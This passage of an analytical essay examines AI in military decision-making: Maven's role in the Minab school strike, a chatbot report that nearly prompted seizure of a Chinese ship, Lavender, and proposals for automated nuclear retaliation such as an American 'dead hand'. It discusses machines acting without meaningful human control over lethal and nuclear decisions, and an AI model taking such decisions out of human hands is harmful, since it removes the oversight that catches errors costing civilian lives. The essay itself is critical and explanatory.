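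Generative AI's role is less certain. The Washington Post reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude and that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Brennan Center adds that the military was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal. Neither report establishes how often officers rejected suggestions, or which suggestions came from the language model rather than older software.

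According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is 24 hours divided by 1,000, not a measured time. If 20 teams had shared the work, each would have had nearly half an hour per target. Planners had also prepared targets before the war began. The actual time per target could therefore have been much longer than 86 seconds, or shorter for some.

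A higher tempo raises the number of mistakes even if the software is as accurate as the staff it replaces. If one target in 200 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes one mistake every two days on average, while one that strikes 1,000 makes about five on the first day, before anyone can learn from them. Defense One (2026) warned during the war that the push to deploy AI faster could overwhelm planners' ability to check their data.

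### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Klare put the toll at more than 170.

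The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. News reports in March described a preliminary internal review that found the United States was probably responsible, and officials involved in the full Pentagon investigation have since anonymously told Bloomberg the same. The Pentagon has not released the investigation's report, and in October officials there intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but the mission's findings are not binding.

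The officials said the error was years old. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database used in targeting.

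Somebody then entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. So the evidence does not suggest that software discovered the school and proposed it as a target. Nor does it show whether software or people moved the site up the list, or whether Claude was involved at all. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to strike.

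Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may be true of the program, but it leaves out how people used it. The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. An officer who believes the software has checked the date of an image has no reason to check it himself, even if he would have done so with a paper file.

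The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm reduction teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts. Staff working by hand from the same database might also have chosen the school, but they would have worked more slowly, and each extra person who opened a recent image would have had a chance to see the playground.

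After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, the kind of software that speeds up making a target list can also check the list, but someone has to ask for that check before the war begins.

### The Chinese ship

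The error at Minab began with people and passed through the software unnoticed, but in another case from the same war, the error reportedly came from the software itself. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to seize a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's story, a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts and wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

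The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This step may have done as much harm as the mistake itself. In the usual format, a chatbot's answer no longer looks like something to check, because readers can assume somebody already has. Officials who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence.

Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it and discovered the error. The published accounts do not explain what prompted the closer look. One source said the report "almost started a war", a personal judgement of what a boarding might have led to. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying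 or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* also notes the uncertainty about the chatbot. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

If the account is right, a human check worked, though very late. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers only about 28 kilometres in an hour and is easy to find again, so the officials risked almost nothing by taking a second look. They could also go back to the original information, which a commander looking at a dot on a map may not be able to do.

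### The dispute over Lavender

The most disputed case is Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used, according to press reports, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Responsible Statecraft states that Israeli forces largely ignored a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested and takes from it only that operators reportedly spent little time reviewing each proposed target. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

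Even the 10 per cent figure is ambiguous. In a hypothetical population of 500,000 men, 25,000 are fighters, and software flags nine in ten of them, or 22,500. If "10 per cent" means that one flagged man in ten is a civilian, the list also contains 2,500 civilians. If it means that the software flags one civilian in ten (the false-positive rate), the list contains 47,500 civilians, who make up about two thirds of the people on it. A reviewer would need to know which kind of list he had before deciding how long to spend on each name. The public record is not enough to establish which meaning, if either, applies to Lavender.

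### The triage trap

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns of a "triage trap", in which software decides which options reach the commander before he starts to weigh them. This differs from the problem studied by automation-bias researchers, whose subjects had the contrary evidence in front of them but gave it too little weight. In Talbert's example, aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when a screen that was full of buildings highlights one of them. The commander can approve or refuse the strike, but he cannot choose a building he never sees.

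Telling such a commander to be more sceptical does little good, because he has no other evidence to check against what he is shown. In the earlier formula for catching a false shot, r = t × s × a, the software may increase t, the chance that he has time to look for a contradiction, but reduce s, the chance that he then finds one. Suppose that a is 0.9 throughout. A rushed officer with a full file might have a t of 0.5 and an s of 0.4, and would stop 18 per cent of wrong strikes. With more time but only one highlighted building, he might have a t of 0.9 and an s of 0.1, and would stop about 8 per cent. With both the time and the full file, he would stop about 32 per cent.

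A commander who sees only the software's best match is also easy for an enemy to fool, because the enemy needs to build only one decoy that matches better than the real target. Talbert cites public accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from the real forces. The side that fell for them reportedly lost around half its strength.

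Talbert's main proposal is that doctrine should specify the decisions for which a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. For the vehicle under the trees, the screen would show both readings with their probabilities, the age of the image, and perhaps what a second photograph would settle. He also proposes some smaller measures. The person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike, and analysts should record their own view before they see the machine's confidence score. Whoever authorises a strike should state in one sentence why the target qualifies now, and questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.

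These measures would take fairly little work for one important strike but a great deal for a thousand. With three explanations per target, somebody would have to read 3,000. Software that has to produce alternatives could also easily end up repeating an old staff trick, which is to offer the general one serious plan and two absurd ones. Talbert accepts that the measures take time and staff, and he would relax some of them in missile defence. He wants to keep them for irreversible decisions, above all deliberate strikes that raise questions of law or escalation.

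Requiring rival explanations might not have been enough at Minab, because the 2019 note that could have supported one was in another system. Displaying the date of the last human review would have been a simpler requirement. The date would not have revealed a school, but seeing that nobody had reviewed the entry for years would have given an officer a reason to open a recent photograph.

### Staffs have always filtered

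The obvious reply to Talbert is that commanders have never seen all the options. Richards and Arrington point out that each section of a military staff works through its own share of the information and passes up a judgement. A colonel who leaves a village off the map because he considers it unimportant removes a choice without the commander knowing, just as software does. People also fail to filter well when they have too much information to handle. In the third DASH experiment they had only 20 pages to remember, whereas reports arrive continuously in a real headquarters.

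Staff officers also filter what a commander sees, but they differ from software in some ways. A commander can ask an officer what he left out, and over several months he learns which officers are too cautious and which are too confident. Officers also disagree with one another. Although they share training and rumours, they are less likely to all overlook the same fact than if they relied on the same database and software.

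Richards and Arrington want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving mostly intact the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it. They acknowledge that a small staff copes less well when a network link fails or a section chief is lost in a crisis. A less obvious drawback is that an officer who has only ever received the finished picture may not know that an entry is eight years old, because people learn where a picture is weak by assembling it by hand.

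Pfaff thinks this change in people's work can be an improvement. As machines sort the data and suggest explanations, people move from assembling the picture to working out what it means. In his example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles as too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. The soldiers suspect either a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defences, and direct the software to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other. Used this way, the software gives the commander more possibilities to consider than he would have without it. The example is imaginary, but it shows that the trap depends on how people design and use a system and is not an inevitable result of using AI.

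Like Scharre, Pfaff worries that people cannot check a machine's plan or forecast the way they can check its reading of an image. He adds that even the result may not show whether a plan was good, since a failed plan may have been the best one available. He would therefore assess the whole system of people, data and machines by whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, supports plausible explanations and improves with feedback. These qualities are harder to measure than the share of valid plans in an experiment, but they are closer to what a commander needs.

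### Where the saved time goes

When the enemy sets the deadline, as with the air base waiting for a missile attack, each minute that faster information saves is another minute for judgement.

When a headquarters works through a list of fixed targets, the result depends on how long the list is. Suppose a team has W minutes of working time, N targets to prepare and P minutes of preparation for each. If the same people prepare and judge the targets, the time left to judge each one is

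W/N − P

The table uses invented figures for a team with ten hours, or 600 minutes.

| | Preparation per target | Number of targets | Time left to judge each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 60 min | 8 | 15 min |
| With software, same list | 5 min | 8 | 70 min |
| With software, longer list | 5 min | 30 | 15 min |
| With software, ten times as many | 5 min | 80 | 2.5 min |

The same software can more than quadruple the time a team has to think about each target, or take away most of it. This team could strike nearly four times as many targets as before without spending less time judging each one, but if it struck ten times as many, its members would do little except approve them. Cutting staff can also use up the time the software saves. With half the people, the team would have only 5 minutes for each target on a list of 30.

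Someone above the team usually decides how long the target list is. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault on Iran left less time to settle the targets. Planners hoped such an assault would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the site in Minab had not moved in years, so only the plan set a deadline for checking it.

Extra time also helps more with some questions than with others. According to the War on the Rocks article, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser answer whether a force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser answer whether it should. Software can shorten much of the work on the legal question by assembling the evidence and estimating the damage. In the article's hypothetical case, an enemy commander is in a compound near a cultural site. Killing him would be lawful, but he is secretly in touch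 with people exploring a ceasefire. A targeting database is unlikely to include those talks. An officer with 70 minutes to decide can telephone the diplomat who knows about them, but will probably approve the strike if given only two and a half minutes.

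## Should any part of a nuclear response be automatic?

A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond, and a mistake could kill millions of people. Detecting an attack is already partly automated. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of US nuclear command published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that by the 1970s US satellites used automated recognition to detect the heat of a missile launch. People disagree about whether a machine should also choose and order the response.

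### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. An enemy who thought an order might fail would have less reason to fear retaliation, while a weapon that could launch without an order might start a war by accident.

Nuclear forces must never launch without an order and must always carry out a genuine one, but safeguards that serve one of these requirements often weaken the other. The United States requires two people to confirm and carry out critical steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that each officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without an order and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act on a genuine one. If the two behave independently, requiring both cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch to 1 in 100 million, but a genuine order now fails about 2 times in 100 instead of 1.

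Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI, used properly, might make nuclear weapons both more reliable and safer. This is possible in principle, because a better test of whether an attack or an order is genuine can reduce both mistaken launches and mistaken failures to launch. Requiring a second officer, by contrast, makes every launch harder, whether or not the order is genuine.

### Launch on warning

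Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Its main purpose is to use missiles in fixed silos before the enemy can destroy them. Hays distinguishes it from launch under attack, which waits for the first explosions, and from riding out the attack, which waits until the first strike is over. US plans contain elements of all three, and the government deliberately leaves its choice unclear.

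Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and at only minutes for some others, including submarine-launched missiles. In that time, satellites must detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars, which work on a different principle, must confirm it. Officers hold a series of increasingly urgent conferences. The president consults his advisers, proves his identity with a code and chooses from prepared options, and a command centre sends encrypted orders to the forces. The president can recall a bomber, but nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

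### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States may need an automated system because warning time is shrinking. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin feared that stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would leave too little time for any decision. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

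Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer different attacks. AI would then detect an attack, select the approved response and direct the forces. They also considered building forces that could survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, and placing missiles close enough to an adversary to put it under the same time pressure, in the hope that it would negotiate. They accepted that every option carried significant risk, and said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond rather than which remedy the country chose.

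Their 2024 article in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, gave more detail. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the response he had chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response by itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy he had done so.

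The manual mode is much easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin point out that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide and would never have practised, since presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. Choosing calmly beforehand could help, but it might also tie the president to assumptions that no longer hold. The automatic mode works only if the real attack closely resembles one of the scenarios. Navies have studied many anti-ship missiles, but no nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons, so even the closest scenario may not resemble a real attack very closely.

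As a safeguard, the system would pass on an assessment only if several algorithms of different design agreed, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed. But if each of three algorithms independently detects 95 per cent of attacks, all three detect only about 86 per cent, and in the remaining cases a person takes over with less time than before. The algorithms may also agree on a false alarm if they all use data from the same misleading sensor.

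In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes the premise that leaders now have less time to respond to a nuclear attack. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic vehicle that is launched by rocket and then glides to its target, is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning, though less idea of where it will land. Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but could not reach command posts far inland. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could reach Washington with little warning, but O'Brien sees no sign that this danger has grown since the Cold War.

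A rough calculation supports him on the six-minute missile. At five times the speed of sound, it would cover about 550 kilometres in that time, so an attacker would have to launch it fairly near its target. From the Atlantic it could hit Washington but not the missile silos deep in the interior, so it threatens the people who would order a nuclear response more than the weapons they would use.

### What Perimeter left to people

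The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in the 1980s to deal with this danger. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand", but in most descriptions a person makes the final decision. The table combines accounts from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) and *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), with some details from Lowther and McGiffin. All of these sources rely on public reports about a secret system.

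| Step | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|
| Switch the system on when the leadership fears it may lose control of its forces | Soviet leaders |
| Look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil in radiation, ground movement and air pressure | Sensors |
| Check for a link to the leadership, and wait a set time for a signal | Machine |
| If there is none, pass launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker | Machine |
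| Decide whether to launch | The officer |
| Send launch codes to the surviving forces from missiles fitted with transmitters | Machine |

The 2024 article in War on the Rocks describes a launch directly after the loss of contact, with no mention of an officer. If that version were right, Perimeter would be fully automatic once switched on. The other accounts are more convincing because they are more specific on this point, but they may rely on the same few original sources.

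On the usual account, Perimeter's machinery gave an officer the authority to launch, and he then decided whether to use it. This could make a hasty decision less likely, because Soviet leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to act on a doubtful warning. But the officer would have had to decide while cut off from his superiors, after a machine had indicated that they were probably dead. Nobody outside the system knows how free he would have felt to refuse.

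The American proposal would automate more than Perimeter did and act on weaker evidence. Perimeter required explosions on Soviet territory and silence from the leadership. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin describe would respond to weapons still in flight, without an officer making the final decision. According to Depp and Scharre, Russian officials called Perimeter "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

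### Petrov's five missiles

Early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more, one after another.

As Scharre told the story to 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew that the satellites behind the warning were new and that such new technology often did not work. He also thought that five missiles made no sense, because a country that decided to attack would fire everything it could at once. He called the operators of the ground radars, which should have detected missiles coming over the horizon, but the operators saw nothing. Petrov later said that he had thought the chances were 50/50 but had a feeling something was wrong. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The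 satellites had registered sunlight glinting off clouds as the flash of launches.

The warning system had no information about its own poor reliability or how an American attack would probably begin, and it could not account for the consequences of a mistake. Its designers could have supplied some of this. Even a simple rule requiring radar confirmation of the launch would have prevented an automatic response to the satellite warning. The absence of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm in the first few minutes, when real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon, but it became stronger as time passed.

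As with the armed man in the alley, better prediction would not have settled what to do. A machine with the same information might also have put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent. Somebody would still have had to judge whether wrongly reporting an attack would be worse than wrongly dismissing one, as Petrov in effect decided it would be.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that Stanislav Petrov decided not to pass the false warning of a missile attack in 1983 up the chain of command, but Scharre writes that he reported a malfunction. In both accounts, the decision to retaliate belonged to his superiors, who might also have doubted the warning.

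His success is also weak evidence of how people behave on average. At 95 per cent confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with only one officer in twenty making the same choice. No other false alarm has led to a launch, including one in 1979 when a training tape at the US air defence command caused a warning of a Soviet attack. That is reassuring, but even ten harmless alarms in a row would not rule out a fatal mistake in about one alarm in four.

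### How often an alarm is real

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system gives one false alarm a year and detects 95 per cent of attacks, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Over 1,000 years it would give about 1,000 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 would be real.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Every figure is invented, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

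| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,050 |
| The system detects every attack | 1 in 1,000 |
| It gives one false alarm in ten years | 1 in 106 |
| A radar must confirm the alarm. It confirms 95% of real attacks and 1 in 1,000 false alarms | Just under 1 in 2 |
| No radar, but a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 for that week | 1 in 3 |

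The answer depends far more on rejecting false alarms than on detecting more attacks, which hardly changes it. The radar helps so much because the example assumes that whatever fools the satellite will seldom fool the radar. The expected-loss rule that favours automatic fire against a missile close to a warship favours a human check here by a very large margin, if the check has any real chance of catching a mistake that would start a nuclear war.

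Lowther and McGiffin would have the president consider automatic mode during a crisis, when an alarm is much more likely to be real. Even then, two out of three alarms in the example would be false. The real proportion could be higher, because false alarms may also become more common when forces are moving and communications are failing. O'Brien adds that an enemy may feed false data to sensors before a war and attack the sensors once it begins. He expects people to struggle with the resulting data and sees no sign that a computer would do better.

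### How VRYAN corrupted its own data

If the meaning of an alarm depends so much on how likely an attack is, it seems sensible to estimate that likelihood beforehand. The Soviet Union tried this in the 1980s with VRYAN, an intelligence system meant to predict a surprise American attack. It tracked possible signs of preparation, such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior political and military leaders.

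According to Scharre, the KGB judged its officers by how much information they brought in, so they filed reports whether or not they had found anything, and the data was bogus. Suppose 50 officers each have a one-in-ten chance of seeing the sign they watch for in an ordinary week. Honest officers would send about five reports. If half of those who saw nothing reported something anyway, there would be about 27, and a computer with a baseline of five would classify an ordinary week as an emergency. A better algorithm would solve this problem only if it could identify the invented reports.

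Scharre opposes using AI in the same role, to combine indicators into a probability of attack that nobody could check.

### An AI that argues for a false alarm

Scharre does support tracking mobile missile launchers with image classifiers, which developers can test. Knowing more about where an adversary's launchers are makes a surprise attack harder and a warning easier to check.

The same ability could frighten the country that owns the launchers. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considers reliable tracking of launchers and submarines especially destabilising, because a government that expects to lose its weapons has more reason to use them early. Shanahan is a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Scharre thinks a disarming strike is extremely unlikely to work. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance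 of destroying each of 100 launchers would miss five on average and have less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all. But Scharre agrees that the owner may still feel vulnerable and build more weapons, and he suspects this is partly why China is building up its nuclear forces.

AI could also find connections in evidence that people have missed. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. According to O'Brien, analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, US commanders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba without this strong evidence that nuclear warheads were there. Software that matched the photographs in time would have given the president a fact he could check and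 interpret himself.

Scharre suggests training an AI to generate arguments that an alarm is false. During an alert, it might list possible explanations such as a loaded training tape, a recent scientific rocket launch, or a faulty sensor. Its designers would deliberately bias it toward that conclusion because false alarms are much more common than attacks.

A persuasive innocent explanation would not be strong evidence of a false alarm by itself. Suppose the AI found a plausible one for 90 per cent of false alarms but also for 60 per cent of real attacks. Officers who had put the chance of an attack at one in three should lower it only to one in four after hearing such an explanation. The explanation would help mostly by giving them something more specific to check than an overall probability of attack would. They could look for a training tape or telephone the rocket range, and the answer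 might settle the matter.

The wording of a machine's output can affect whether an analyst looks for more evidence. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects a missile being fuelled in an image. An analyst who reads "fuelling" may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the image alone may not support.

### Reducing the need to hurry

Depp and Scharre would respond to faster weapons by strengthening the forces that can survive a first strike. The United States always has ballistic missile submarines at sea, so a president who waits to find out whether an attack is real may lose the missiles in silos but can still retaliate. The president loses less by waiting if more of the force can survive.

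Lowther and McGiffin object that riding out an attack means accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to the remaining forces. These are serious losses, but launching on warning would not prevent most of the deaths, because retaliation cannot stop warheads already in flight. Launching on warning could save the silo-based missiles and perhaps destroy weapons the enemy had held back. The stronger argument for speed is that an enemy who doubts that orders will get through may be more willing to attack.

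O'Brien suggests other ways to protect the orders, including mobile command posts, backup communications and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so that he could stay in the air longer. He also suggests giving submarine captains sealed letters of instruction in case the government is destroyed, as British prime ministers do. Hays notes that there is no public evidence that American submarines carry such letters. Like Perimeter, a letter makes retaliation possible after the leaders are dead, but it doesn't rely on a computer to determine that an attack has happened.

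Automation can also give the president more time to decide, as a faster network does for the commander of an air base under attack. If a submarine-launched missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, and confirming the warning, gathering advisers and sending out orders take 11 of them, the president has four minutes to decide. Software that halved those 11 minutes would leave nine and a half. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people, but he cautions that faster processing can bypass the sensors needed to confirm an attack.

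None of this would deter a government that wanted an automatic system to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz presented British members of parliament and two samples of the British public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. All three studies provided some evidence that people found the threats more credible, or were more willing to back down, when they were automated, but the results were not consistent. The reasoning resembles a game of chicken in which one driver throws away the steering wheel so that the other has to swerve. Survey answers may not predict what a government would do in a crisis, but they suggest that some governments could see an advantage in giving up control. If two opposing governments both did so, neither would be able to back down.

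### Promises of human control

The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that people would stay in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command repeated this to the Senate in March 2025. Congress declared in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year that AI should not compromise the principle that launching nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times. Britain, France and the United States made a joint commitment to human control the same year, although Shanahan points out that its text does not mention AI.

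In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in a non-binding statement that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Wider agreement has been difficult even among friendly governments. The draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

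By late 2026 there was no binding agreement to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February, and that year's review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without consensus. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other areas of either subject.

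Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI at APEC* gives a second-hand account of a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were discussing an agreement on human control. The leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no time frame and announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

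The existing promises also do not define their central term. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer may hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch, or must first understand the data and form his own view. They think current US policy would rule out a system like Perimeter, but a looser promise that "a human" will decide might allow it, since an officer in a bunker would meet that requirement. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that China and the United States do not use the same words for different amounts of automation. Neither government had officially endorsed the proposals.

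Verification would be difficult even with a good definition. Inspectors can count silos, and submarines when they return to port, but the degree of human control depends on software and procedures. No nuclear power will let a rival examine these, because the evidence that proves compliance could also reveal how to disable the system. Even an inspection might not prove much, because the owner of a system with the two modes that Lowther and McGiffin propose could switch it from manual to automatic as soon as the inspectors left.

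Scharre thinks some promises do not need verification. If the United States considers automated launch unwise, it has no reason to adopt it just because another country has, and it loses little by promising not to. He compares this with biological weapons, which the United States gave up and would still not want even if others kept small secret programmes. The argument holds only if a government believes that automation would make it less safe, and Lowther and McGiffin do not believe this.

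It is also unclear how far AI has already entered these systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, thought it highly likely that integration was already under way in the United States. They cited Strategic Command's view that AI is central to modernisation, and work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the American nuclear weapons establishment. The companies' work is weak evidence because it concerns research and model testing rather than the systems that carry warnings and orders.

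Shanahan worries more about AI outside the nuclear system, in the ordinary intelligence and planning tools that influence what leaders believe. A president could keep every promise about human control and still base a decision on an assessment that a chatbot helped write, as American officials nearly did with the Chinese ship. Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment used to develop nuclear options.

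## Does a faster enemy force people out of the decision?

A military may have good reasons to keep people in a decision but still remove them because it expects a rival to do the same. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, "even if they're bad", while American machines were still only helping people. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, traces the question to a talk at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

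Work's question goes further than the case for automatic missile defence. A captain lets his ship fire by itself because he already knows the right response and a person would be too slow to give it. The Terminators in Work's question might choose the wrong response and still win because they chose first. If so, militaries would have to automate even decisions that machines make badly.

Work was raising a worry, not recommending that the Pentagon build Terminators. Axios' later profile of him, *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), predicts that success in battle will increasingly depend on making "algorithmically aided decisions faster", which still leaves the decision to a person.

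### The speed race as a game

Scharre describes the problem as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. A simple game with two states and invented numbers shows how it works.

Each state either keeps people in its decisions or automates them. Let s be what a state gains, and its rival loses, when it alone decides at machine speed. Let c be what a state loses because the machine makes worse decisions. If both automate, their speed advantages cancel out, but each loses a further k because the fighting moves too fast for it to control. With s at 3 and both c and k at 1, the results are as follows, with state A's score first.

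| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

State A does better by automating whether or not B does, since it gets 2 rather than 0 if B keeps people in its decisions, and −2 rather than −3 if B automates. The same is true of B, so both automate and get −2, although each would have got 0 if both had kept people in their decisions. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

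A state gains by automating alone only if s is greater than c, and by automating in reply to a rival only if s is greater than c + k. If the machine's decisions are so bad that c is 4, a state should keep people in the decision whatever its rival does. If c is 1 but k is 4, each state would like to be the only one to automate, but neither should follow a rival that has already done so. Work's question depends on speed being worth more than good decisions, which is plausible when choosing which of two incoming missiles to shoot first, but much less so when deciding whether to sink another country's ship in peacetime.

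States also have to guess whether their rivals have automated. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a military can count another country's aircraft and tanks, but can hardly tell without fighting whose swarming algorithm is better. A government that cannot see whether its rival has automated may do so itself as a precaution.

People often confuse this race with a race to buy the technology first. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has said that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins", according to Lawfare. He meant how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and he accepted "imperfect alignment" as the lesser risk. But hurried adoption can make a military's decisions worse, which raises c. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition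 later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

### Battlefield singularity and hyperwar

Some Chinese scholars call the end point of this race a "battlefield singularity", at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. Scharre cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College and a 2017 CNAS report by Elsa Kania with the phrase in its title. American writers call much the same idea "hyperwar", a term they take from a 2017 article by the retired general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain.

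In Scharre's version of hyperwar, thousands of drones on each side react to one another along a whole front. People can change the drones' general instructions but cannot intervene in a particular fight. Commanders normally try to act faster than the enemy can decide. In a hyperwar, a government's own forces would also act faster than the government could decide, which would make the war hard to limit or end.

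According to the introduction to CNAS's interview *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), "we are hurtling toward" this point. Scharre himself was more cautious, expecting isolated uses of autonomous weapons in the next five to ten years and something approaching hyperwar in perhaps 30 or 40.

Scharre thinks the main obstacle is how slowly militaries change. The US Air Force, for example, has its drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in a kind of cockpit on the ground. The Army, which cares less about pilots, accepted automated take-off and landing sooner on much the same aircraft. Real armed forces therefore respond to a rival's automation more slowly than the states in the game. But Scharre's dates are a personal forecast, and a major war could bring them forward.

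### The flash crash of May 2010

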